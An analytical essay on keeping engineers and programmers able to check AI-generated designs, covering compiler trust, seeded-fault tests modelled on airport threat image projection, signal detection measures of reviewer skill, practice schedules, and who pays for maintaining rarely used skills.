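**A compiler's input settles what its output must do.** The programmer has already decided how the program should behave, whereas a request to an AI usually leaves much of the design open. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a number. All three gave the obvious translation, but the two versions can differ when the number is the largest its C type can hold, because C leaves the result undefined and Python gives a bigger number. Newer models may point this out, but they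 can't tell from the C code alone what the programmer wanted to happen.

Compilers and synthesis tools took over translation, but programmers still designed their programs and chip designers still wrote RTL, and that work taught them to judge a design. An AI that chooses the structure of a program or the size of a beam takes over that work too, so the history of compilers is much less reassuring than it first seems.

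Eline argues that programmers trust compilers because developers can find the cause of a bug, fix it and add a test that will show if it returns. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model's internal parameters. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that all engineering consists of combining unreliable, unpredictable components. This is a fair answer if a firm checks a design and then keeps it, because it doesn't matter that the AI would produce a different design next time. But if the firm has the AI generate a new design after every change, the earlier check doesn't cover the new design.

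Millions of programs pass through the same few compilers, so somebody is likely to run into a bug before it does much damage. NASTRAN, the program used to analyse the Sleipner platform, was also popular, but the faulty model of the tricell was specific to that platform, so no other user could come across the error. Most AI-generated designs are similarly specific to one project. Complaints from an AI's other users may reveal its general tendencies, but they won't reveal a flaw that will crack a particular bracket.

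GCC's low error rate reflects its long use. In a test with a million random programs, Yang and colleagues found that its newest version produced wrong code about 0.005 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues, also using Csmith, found that an AI-written compiler initially miscompiled six of 100 programs, more than a thousand times GCC's rate. The comparison is rough because the tests differed and the new compiler was only days old. The agents later made repairs, but the researchers retested the compiler on the same 100 programs, so the results don't show how often it would fail on new ones.

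**An independent check exists, and someone acts on it.** Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, so comparing outputs is a very effective way to find compiler errors. AI-written code and digital logic can often be checked this well with a second implementation or a proof tool. A second AI reviewer is a poorer substitute because language models often make the same mistakes. Structures have fewer independent checks, and even a direct measurement is useless if the people responsible explain it away, as they did at Hartford.

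**Enough specialists keep the skill.** LLVM's developers often took only hours to fix the bugs that Csmith found. Because programmers share compilers, a small group of specialists can protect them all. There are enough specialists to check AI-generated designs for now, since most practising engineers trained before AI could design much. But if every design is different and needs its own expert check, the number of experts has to grow with the number of designs.

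### Could AI come to meet these conditions?

In software, AI could meet several of them by writing the shared tool rather than each separate design. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents rebuilt CompCert in Lean, with a new correctness proof, in six weeks. 22,062 tests against the original found 37 discrepancies. Two came from programs whose behaviour C leaves undefined, and the other 35 came from mixing code from compilers that pass data in different ways. Once such a compiler exists, it translates by fixed rules and anyone can use it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

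AI can also do some of the specialists' repair work. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports tests of Axon, a partly verified compiler that an agent wrote under human supervision. At first, most random tests exposed a defect or an optimisation that Axon's checker rejected. Agents repaired all of these problems, and after a modest number of repairs, newly generated tests passed too.

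The harder condition to meet is that each input determines a single output. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) proposes a language in which people write only specifications. An AI writes the program and must prove that the program meets the specification and that the specification allows only one output for each input. To ask for the largest number in a list, for example, a programmer states that the answer is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. For the list 3, 7, 5, only 7 fits. If the programmer forgets to say that the answer is in the list, 8 and 100 also fit, and the system rejects the specification as ambiguous.

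Henniger and colleagues argue that with both proofs, people would almost never need to read the generated code. The proofs do not cover how fast the program runs, and they depend on the proof checker being sound. A specification can also be unambiguous but wrong. For example, if the programmer reverses the comparison, the answer is always 3, and every proof still succeeds. Someone still has to decide exactly what the program should do in every case, which is much of the work of designing it. A programmer who wrote such specifications would lose practice at coding but keep a good deal of practice at design.

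Structures are further from meeting the conditions, because no specification can guarantee that the finished joint will behave like the one in the model. AI could still have helped at Sleipner by building a second model from the drawings alone and comparing the two models' results for shear in every wall. At Hartford, the roof sagged twice as far as predicted, and AI could have worked out what that implied about the frame's stiffness. But the engineers already knew about the sag, so the AI's warning would have helped only if someone with the power to stop construction had taken it seriously.

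## How can a firm tell whether its engineers can still check?

Firms already count the designs they finish, the changes they approve and the faults customers report. These figures can all look good while engineers get worse at finding errors. Output rises because AI works fast. Approvals rise if the AI makes fewer mistakes, but also if reviewers stop checking.

Counting reviews doesn't help much either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked at leading open-source AI projects. The share of non-AI changes that got a review held steady near 80 percent, but human comments per line of code fell to between 36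 and 46 percent of their 2024 level, a drop that a manager tracking only the review rate would have missed.

The firm ultimately cares about escaped faults, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how people reviewed each faulty output and when the fault was discovered. Such records are worth keeping, but they are slow to show a decline in checking because a fault can go unnoticed for years, as when a badly designed bracket finally cracks. Even if every fault were discovered immediately, there would be too few to show a decline quickly. Suppose the invented firm lets 2 faults through per 1,000 circuit blocks, and 3 once its checkers are out of practice. If it designs 1,000 blocks a year, it would need about 39 years of records from before the change and 39 from after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

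### Planting known errors

A firm can get an answer much sooner by planting errors. It copies some finished designs, puts a realistic fault into some of the copies and leaves the rest sound. Engineers review all the copies with the AI switched off, reject any they would not sign off and identify the fault in each. The firm calculates the share of faults they found and the share of sound designs they wrongly rejected. It repeats the test with new faults, perhaps every year.

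Engineers have to point to the fault because a rejection can be right by luck. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 AI models chip code to review. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent.

Working on copies avoids an embarrassing accident. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* passes on a standard warning that inserting faults into software "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". The same page shows how seeded faults can help estimate the number of real ones:

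real faults in total ≈ real faults found ÷ share of seeded faults found

If testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones, there were probably about 300 real faults, so about 81 remain. This estimate holds only if the real faults are as easy to find as the seeded ones. If they are harder to find, more than 81 remain.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose seeded tests for the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies. They know of no company that has run one on its human reviewers and published the result. Other fields offer precedents. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose correct results only their examiners know.

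Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar test on 36 people with at least basic Python. An AI agent wrote short functions for them, some with a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants could question the agent, so this was not a test of unaided skill. They fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their results. In 79 percent of the failures, they had rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so a firm can't replace the test by asking engineers how sure they are. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent. Each of those groups had only six or seven people, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that such a test detects differences in skill.

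### Imaginary bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience with seeded tests. In *threat image projection*, software adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. Airports typically do this to 1 to 4 percent of bags, and European rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

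Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They judged this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. In the last half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 images, because nearly everyone scored well and there was less difference to detect. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in the last half-year would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw.

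The scores predicted performance on real objects. The airport also sent people through with actual prohibited items, and screeners found 79 percent of those hidden in bags. A screener whose score on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean a screener would find 90 percent of real items.

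Some projected images are easier to spot because they look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would be 12.8 percent without the flaws instead of 11.7 percent, a small bias. Familiarity with the images may be a bigger source of bias. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether scores at their airport rose over the four years because screeners got better at finding threats or because they had come to know the images.

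An engineering firm can't run this many tests. A screener judges a bag in seconds, and in an average half-year each screener saw 345 projected threats, while an engineer may need an hour to check one circuit block. Most firms could therefore tell whether their engineers have got worse as a group, but not which individuals have.

### How many faults are enough?

Suppose a team finds 40 of 50 seeded faults, or 80 percent. Another 50 faults of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, and a standard formula (the Wilson interval) shows how different the team's true rate could plausibly be:

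(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, which runs from 67 to 89 percent. Smaller tests give much wider intervals. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12 seeded defects, which is compatible with a true rate from 55 to 95 percent.

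Detecting a decline takes more faults, because both rounds are uncertain. For a fall from 80 to 60 percent, the number needed in each round is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The 1.96 limits to 5 percent the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real change, and the 0.84 gives the firm an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The firm therefore needs about 80 faults per round. With 50, it would miss the fall about four times in ten. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290 faults per round, so most firms could detect a sharp decline in skill but not a gradual one.

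Even 80 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the results are independent. If ten engineers review eight faults each, one engineer's bad day affects eight results. Faults also vary widely in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another. Easier faults in the second round can therefore hide a real decline. To prevent this, the firm can make two sets of faults, give each set to half the engineers, and swap the sets in the next round, so that both rounds contain the same faults but no engineer sees the same fault twice.

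### Missing a fault or not wanting to flag it

A firm that scores reviewers only on the faults they find can pick the wrong one. Among the AI models Mahmud tested, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8 percent of faulty modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5 percent. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59 percent of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8 percent.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates the ability to tell flawed designs from sound ones from the willingness to flag. It assumes that every design arouses some degree of suspicion, that flawed designs arouse more on average, and that a reviewer flags a design when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound designs, in standard deviations:

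*d*′ = *z*(share of faults found) − *z*(share of sound designs rejected)

In this formula, *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.1) is −1.28. Here are three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Faults found | Sound designs rejected | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Omar | 60% | 2% | 2.31 |
| Lena | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

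Omar and Lena find equally few faults, but for different reasons. Lena has trouble telling flawed designs from sound ones, so she probably needs teaching or practice. Omar can tell them apart at least as well as Ruth but needs to be surer before he objects. A course in circuit design would help him little, and it might help more if his manager stopped blaming him for delays when his doubts turn out to be unfounded. If he were as ready to object as Ruth and rejected 10 percent of sound designs, he would find about 85 percent of the faults.

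That prediction assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed designs as among sound ones. It may vary more among flawed designs, because some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible. CASRA (2019), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of 124 airport screeners that compared *d*′ with other measures, one of which in effect assumes twice as much variation among bags with a threat as among bags without one. On that measure Ruth scores 1.88 and Omar 1.62, which reverses their order, and Omar would find only 74 percent of the faults if he objected more readily. To find out which assumption fits, the firm can ask reviewers to rate their suspicion of each design from 1 to 5. The ratings show how many more faults Omar would catch, and how many more sound designs he would reject, if he objected at a lower level of suspicion.

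The test also needs many sound designs. With only 50, Omar's 2 percent rate of wrongly rejecting them represents a single error, and a second would lower his *d*′ from 2.31 to 2.00.

### A supply of realistic faults

Software can produce thousands of seeded faults. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a statement. It then runs the existing tests on each altered version, called a mutant. Mutants that pass reveal gaps in the tests. *GateTruth* (2026) traces the idea to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward and notes that engineers have since applied it to chips. In *VeriBugBench* (2026), the tests that came with a set of chip projects detected on average only 36 percent of the mutants.

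Mutation testing can help a firm choose faults to test its engineers on, although it measures the tests rather than the people. Mutants that get past the tools are better candidates than errors a tool would have caught anyway, once someone has confirmed that they really are faults. The importance of that confirmation is easy to underestimate. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly faulty modules in an early version of the benchmark worked correctly and had failed only because of simulation quirks. Those six accounted for half of the faults the AI reviewers had apparently missed.

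Simple mutants resemble many real errors, but not the ones that matter most here. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 70 percent, mutation testing would have revealed a gap in the tests that let the bug through. Of 50 bugs they sampled from the rest, 23 were of a kind that no obvious mutation could imitate, including errors in specifications. Mutation testing can show whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one, which is much of what engineers will have left to judge if tools take over the simple checks.

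AI errors may also be harder to spot than mutants. Mahmud tested AI reviewers on both in the same 42 chip designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors by AI code generators but only 9 of 504 mutants, perhaps because a mutant changes one visible symbol while an AI's error sits in code written to look right. Human reviewers might not show the same gap, but a firm would be wise to test its engineers with faults from its own AI's designs that later failed. It should also keep adding new faults, because each new model may make different mistakes.

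### When people know it is a test

People who know that a design may contain a planted fault look harder. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap". Participants nearly doubled their success between rounds, more likely because of that suspicion or familiarity with the test than because their programming skill improved so much in one session. In a firm, either effect could hide a real decline in skill between one year's test and the next. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Engineers who still do much of their own design work could be that group if they take the same tests.

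Announced tests also contain far more faults than ordinary work, and radiologists missed far more cancers when researchers hid the test images among routine cases. A firm could run announced tests and also hide faulty designs in its engineers' normal workload. A team that does well only in the announced tests has the skill to find faults but isn't using it in ordinary work.

Hidden tests require a large volume of reviews. With one planted fault in every 50 reviews, a firm would need 4,000 reviews to place 80 faults. A large software company gets through that many in weeks, but a small structural practice might need decades. The firm also has to keep a reliable record of any faults it plants in live designs and remove them before anything gets built.

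Firms with few designs could use the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies. An independent expert picks a recent piece of work and questions the people responsible, who must explain without AI how it works, why they chose it and how it could fail. If nobody properly understands a quarter of a firm's projects, auditing 17 projects at random gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits. An audit is a less direct test than a seeded fault, because an engineer can explain a floor's design well without having asked what the owner plans to store on it.

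## Which practices keep the skill of checking alive?

An audit or a seeded-fault test can show that a team has got worse at checking, but it doesn't make anyone better at it. Most possible remedies come from other fields, and each addresses only some of the reasons a check can fail, such as forgetting or inattention.

### Unaided work on a schedule

Airlines have a well-developed system for maintaining rarely used skills. In the United States, an airline can't use pilots who haven't made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, or in an approved simulator (eCFR, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*). A pilot who falls short has to make three more in front of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient. Captains also need a proficiency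 check every 12 months, and either another check or a simulator course every six months (LegalFix, *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks*).

Pilots can meet these requirements with very little hand-flying. The FAA, the American regulator, has estimated that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time, according to Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). Leonidov points out in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025) that no rule specifically requires pilots to practise hand-flying more often than at their annual checks.

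Aviation regulators have relied on advice to keep pilots practised at flying by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots hand-fly when conditions permit, at least occasionally for an entire departure or arrival. It leaves the decision to the captain and warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends that airlines define when pilots may practise and use flight data to monitor whether hand-flying makes flights less precise. European airlines' own policies range from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

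It is hard to tell what the advice has achieved. According to the US Department of Transportation, airlines don't publish their policies, so the FAA needed a survey to learn how they had responded. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a separate survey of just over 20 airlines, in which 30 percent admitted they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Some respondents said pilots avoid practising because they fear showing up in the flight data. The monitoring that EASA recommends could therefore discourage the practice it is meant to make safe. An engineering firm that used practice results in appraisals would probably discourage practice too.

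The American minimum of three landings also looks too low to keep hand-flying precise. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment landed on average more than twice as often as the rule requires, but they flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots.

An engineering firm could borrow the basic idea and require anyone who hasn't designed a beam without AI for a few months to do so while a colleague watches, before approving any more beam designs. This practice is meant to counter forgetting. It should focus on reasoning, since Casner and colleagues' pilots had more trouble with navigation than with the controls. Practice alone may not be enough, because even the students who kept using the slide rule in Volz's experiment got worse, and they never learned which answers were wrong. An engineer who sizes a beam unaided should therefore compare the result with a worked solution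 the same day.

### How long between sessions?

Leonidov proposes a yearly programme for pilots, with basic hand-flying in a simulator every three months, and is unusual in trying to calculate the interval. He assumes that skill *R* fades exponentially, so that after *t* months without practice

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × *e*^(−λ*t*)

where λ is the rate of forgetting. If skill should never fall below 80 percent of its starting level, the longest permissible gap is

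gap = ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ λ

The gap depends almost entirely on λ, the rate at which skills decay. Leonidov assumes that pilots lose half their mental skills in four months, which makes λ 0.173 and the gap 1.3 months. But the loss he cites is 30 percent, which would make the gap 2.5 months. He attributes that figure to Casner and colleagues, whose experiment tested each pilot only once and so couldn't measure a decline. The review of procedural skills estimated that half is lost after about six and a half months, which would make the gap 2.1 months.

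None of these results supports sessions every three months, by which time mental skills in Leonidov's model have fallen to 59 percent. He keeps that interval because more frequent sessions may not be practical, and adds classroom exercises and hand-flying on ordinary flights to compensate. Nobody has tested the programme. The calculation also assumes that each session fully restores the skill and that everyone forgets at the same rate, regardless of experience. Every two months is a reasonable guess for a firm without its own measurements.

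What engineers do in a practice session may matter as much as how often they have one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research on learning finding that people do better later if they retrieve an answer from memory, called *retrieval practice*, or work it out than if they read it. For a structural engineer, retrieval practice means writing down the load path, the formula and the likely weak points from memory before opening a handbook. Reading through an old calculation takes less effort and probably teaches less.

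### Estimate before looking

Engineers can also practise during ordinary reviews, by estimating each important result before they see the AI's. Suppose an AI has designed a floor with a beam 6 metres long that carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The drawing shows joints that let the ends of the beam turn, so the engineer expects a bending moment at mid-span of

*wL*²/8 = 20 × 6² ÷ 8 = 90 kN·m

She then opens the results and finds 30, exactly a third of her estimate. That ratio is a strong clue that the AI modelled the ends as rigidly fixed, because the mid-span moment would then be *wL*²/24, which is 30 here. She can confirm this by checking the ends. For an evenly loaded beam with identical supports, the magnitudes of the moments at mid-span and at one end add up to *wL*²/8, which is 90 here. If the AI's 30 is right, each joint must resist a moment of 60, which is more than the joints on the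 drawing can resist.

Other mistakes produce other ratios. Suppose the load of 20 kilonewtons per metre includes a safety factor of 1.5, and half of it comes from the floor on each side of the beam.

| AI reports (kN·m) | Estimate ÷ report | A likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5 | The model leaves out the safety factor |
| 45 | 2 | The model includes the floor on only one side |
| 30 | 3 | The model treats the ends as fixed |
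| 22.5 | 4 | The span is 3 metres in the model |

The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. If the engineer misread the load as 15, she would still expect 67.5, more than twice the AI's figure. But a rough estimate won't reveal a 10 percent error, or a wrong load if she takes the load from the same specification as the AI. The load itself is therefore worth estimating now and then from what people will do in the room.

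An engineer who estimates the answer before seeing the AI's has to recall the formula, which is retrieval practice, and she finds out within a minute whether her sense of the right size has drifted. Having her own figure also makes her less likely to accept the AI's just because it is already on the screen. Programmers can do something similar by writing down what a function should return for an empty list before they read the AI's code. No published trial seems to have tested whether engineers who estimate first stay better at checking, but the habit takes only a few minutes per design, and each estimate also helps check that design.

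### Software that makes people decide first

Busy engineers will skip the estimate unless something makes them do it. A firm could have its design software hide the AI's result until they enter their own estimate. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this kind of design on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

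Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to get it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| AI's suggestion behind an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

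The obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall, the obstacles made no detectable difference. The averages imply that people who faced them did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding about 67 percent of the ingredients instead of 72. A firm might accept that trade if a missed fault is much worse than a needless query. The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than waiting half a minute.

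Users' dislike is a drawback, though the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People tended to do better on the AI's wrong answers when they liked and trusted the system less. But on average, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with obstacles and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the versions with obstacles more complex. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from the obstacles on the whole task, which included choosing the replacement.

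All this evidence concerns automation bias in non-experts over a few minutes. It doesn't show that the obstacles preserve any skill. An engineer in a hurry can also type in any number to make the result appear, so the firm would need to look at the estimates occasionally, preferably without punishing bad ones.

### Telling people how they use AI

Maier and colleagues tried a gentler approach, letting people get the AI's answer whenever they wanted and then telling them how that affected their learning. They had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave general guidance by default and the complete answer only on request. After each problem, some received a short message about how they had used the assistant, how much practice they had got as a result and what to watch for in the next problems.

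People who got these messages asked for the complete answer on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six for those who had AI without the messages. They scored a little over 65 percent on the test, compared with 60 percent for those without the messages. Both differences are statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts only changes in the expected direction, but would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test. The messages seem mainly to have reduced repeated requests. After requesting one answer, 56 percent of people with the messages requested the next one too, compared with 70 percent of those without them.

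The 146 people who practised without AI also averaged 65 percent, so the messages at best brought AI users up to the same level. Plain access to the assistant did no clear harm in this experiment. Maier and colleagues suspect this is because people had to ask explicitly for an answer, and fewer than 40 percent of those with plain access ever did. Similarly, among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who asked for explanations understood more than those who delegated the work. A firm could copy this default by setting its assistants to give hints first.

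Rewards worked less well. Some participants earned 10 points for a correct answer without AI or with only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. They used the assistant less but did no better on the test. The points had no cash value, so money might work better, but a firm that rewards its engineers for using less AI may reduce their use of it without helping them learn more.

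These messages mostly address never-skilling, and perhaps people's readiness to give up. They cost almost nothing once the software exists. But participants took the test straight after practising, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts or extends to finding faults in someone else's design.

### Practising on the AI's own errors

In a final-year design course at Dartmouth College, about 120 engineering students used AI to list the ways their projects could fail, then compared the list with their own risk analysis. *Scaffolding the Transition from Student to Engineer* (Monroe, Scheideler and Diamond, 2026) reports that the AI invented technical standards, and that one team's project plan included safety tasks it could not afford. Another team learned from the AI about real standards for a medical device and confirmed them in library databases. Instructors returned several draft reports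 in which students had not checked the AI's work, and found no unchecked AI work in the final reports.

One student concluded, "I have to actually know enough to check it." The lesson is sensible, but the course is weak evidence that such training works. It had no comparison group, the analysis was still in progress, and students who had seen their drafts rejected may just have become better at hiding unchecked work. Verifying the AI's content also took up instructors' time. An invented standard is easy to expose because anyone can look it up, but finding a beam with the wrong supports takes knowledge that students can't get from a warning about AI.

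In medicine, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out six recommendations in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, on behalf of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Doctors should be competent without AI before they use it, understand roughly how it works and train on approved systems. They should also know about automation bias and its opposite, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Hospitals should monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI, and may need a period without AI to see how doctors perform alone.

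At least 90 percent of the experts who voted agreed with each recommendation, but their agreement does not prove that the recommendations work. Mori and colleagues say that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, has tested training in how to work with AI. Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

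For engineers, the most promising version is probably a regular session on faults from the firm's own AI-generated designs. Each engineer first looks for the fault alone, then the group discusses what would have revealed it. Engineers would learn which mistakes their AI tends to make, which should help them decide where to look. As with seeded faults, the firm would have to update the examples with each new model.

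### Design work for juniors

These practices are not enough for a graduate who has never designed anything. She has no skill to refresh, and her estimates will be poor if she has never learned what a 6-metre beam normally looks like. The obvious remedy is to reserve some real design work for juniors, as firms have always done by default.

A junior engineer can design a structure such as a staircase, a canopy or a short retaining wall without AI, while an AI designs it separately. She then compares the two designs and discusses the differences with a senior engineer. If she doesn't see the AI's version before finishing her own, the firm also gets a fairly independent check on the AI. A staircase might take her two days and the AI a few minutes, so she will rarely get this work if managers always assign jobs to whichever is faster.

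No study appears to have compared firms that reserve some design work for engineers with firms that don't. The case for reserving it rests on experiments such as Shen and Tamkin's, in which people learned less when AI did the work. Mori and colleagues want doctors to master basic endoscopy before they use AI in practice, but say there is too little evidence to decide whether training itself should start with or without AI. There is better reason to make the work compulsory, because respondents to the airline survey said that less experienced pilots practise hand-flying less than experienced ones do, though they presumably need it more.

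### A sample year for a team of ten

Suppose a team has seven experienced structural engineers and three juniors. Each engineer works 1,600 hours a year and reviews 200 AI-generated designs. The hours below are illustrative and include preparation.

| Practice | Hours a year | What rests on evidence | What rests on analogy or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten estimate before seeing the AI's result, 6 minutes per design | 200 | Having to think first makes people follow wrong advice less often | That the habit preserves skill |
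| The seven design something without AI for 3 hours every two months, then see a worked solution | 126 | Skills fade without practice | The interval, and that practice at designing helps with checking |
| All ten check four copied designs each quarter, two of them with seeded faults, then see the answers | 200 | Bursts of frequent targets with feedback help people who search images | That the same holds for designs |
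| All ten spend an hour on the AI's own errors in ten months of the year | 120 | Very little | Nearly all of it, by analogy with the Dartmouth course |
| The three juniors design without AI one day a week, with 40 hours of a senior's time for each | 1,080 | People learn less when AI does the work for them | The amount, and the use of real jobs |

The whole programme takes 1,726 hours, or about 11 percent of the team's time. Without the juniors' design days, it takes 646 hours, or about 4 percent. The firm gets back part of the time spent on design days because the juniors' designs are real work. Setting the AI assistant to give hints first and to comment on how people use it adds hardly any hours.

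A team that can't do everything should start with the estimates, because each one checks a design that somebody is about to build. If the team has junior engineers, their design days come next, since the other practices require a skill that juniors may not have. The monthly hour on AI errors has the weakest support and is the easiest to drop.

A single team would take a long time to learn which parts of this programme work. Its ten engineers check 80 seeded faults a year. If five of them skipped the estimates, each half would check 40 faults a year, and it would take about two years to show a difference as large as 60 versus 80 percent of faults caught. Several firms could find out in one year if they used the same seeded faults and pooled their results.

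## Who pays for skill that is rarely used, and who can require it?

Keeping a team of ten engineers in practice could take about a tenth of its working hours. The firm pays for those hours every year but benefits from most of them only when its AI fails or produces a bad design, and by then the engineers may work elsewhere.

### When does a firm gain from keeping people involved?

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this choice over two periods. A worker alone completes a share *s* of her tasks correctly. An AI completes a larger share, α, when it works, but it fails with probability π, and then she has to do the job herself. The firm chooses how much of the work goes through her, from none of it (*h* = 0) to all of it (*h* = 1). Because she is worse than the AI, involving her lowers output now:

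expected output = (1 − π) × [α − δ*h*(α − *s*)] + π*s*

Here δ measures how strongly her involvement affects the result. Her involvement also determines how good she will be in the next period:

next skill = *s* + (1 − π) × [*h*(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − *s*)

An engineer loses skill at rate γ when the AI does the work and gains it at rate φ when she takes part. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from an AI that succeeds about half the time, because they need both good output to learn from and failures to practise on.

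Her skill stays constant when *h* = γ ÷ (φπ + γ), where *h* is the share of work that goes through her and π is the AI's failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. If the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 57 percent of the work has to go through her to maintain her skill. That share rises to 86 percent if the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and to 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm therefore has to send more of the work through her to maintain her skill, even though it needs that skill less often.

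Suppose first that workers can't leave. The firm involves nobody in the second period, because the model has no later period to prepare for. In the first period, it builds skill only until the extra income during future failures no longer covers the output it gives up now and the higher wages it will pay later. In the same example, if the firm expects the AI to fail 35 percent of the time in the second period, the formula gives a target skill of 0.25. At 30 percent, the target falls to 0.08, and the firm stops involving any of the workers the model covers. The example's wage curve makes the drop this steep, but in general the target falls as the expected failure rate falls. If the AI produces better work but fails just as often, the target doesn't change, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working.

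Suppose two identical firms pay the same wages, and workers can move between them. A firm that builds a worker's skill may lose her to the other. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that employers would not pay for training that workers could take elsewhere. Singh and colleagues reach a similar result when workers care little about what a job teaches them: each firm invests no more than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less. When workers care a lot, however, involving them helps a firm recruit. Better AI output then gives firms more reason to involve people, while better reliability can strengthen or weaken that incentive.

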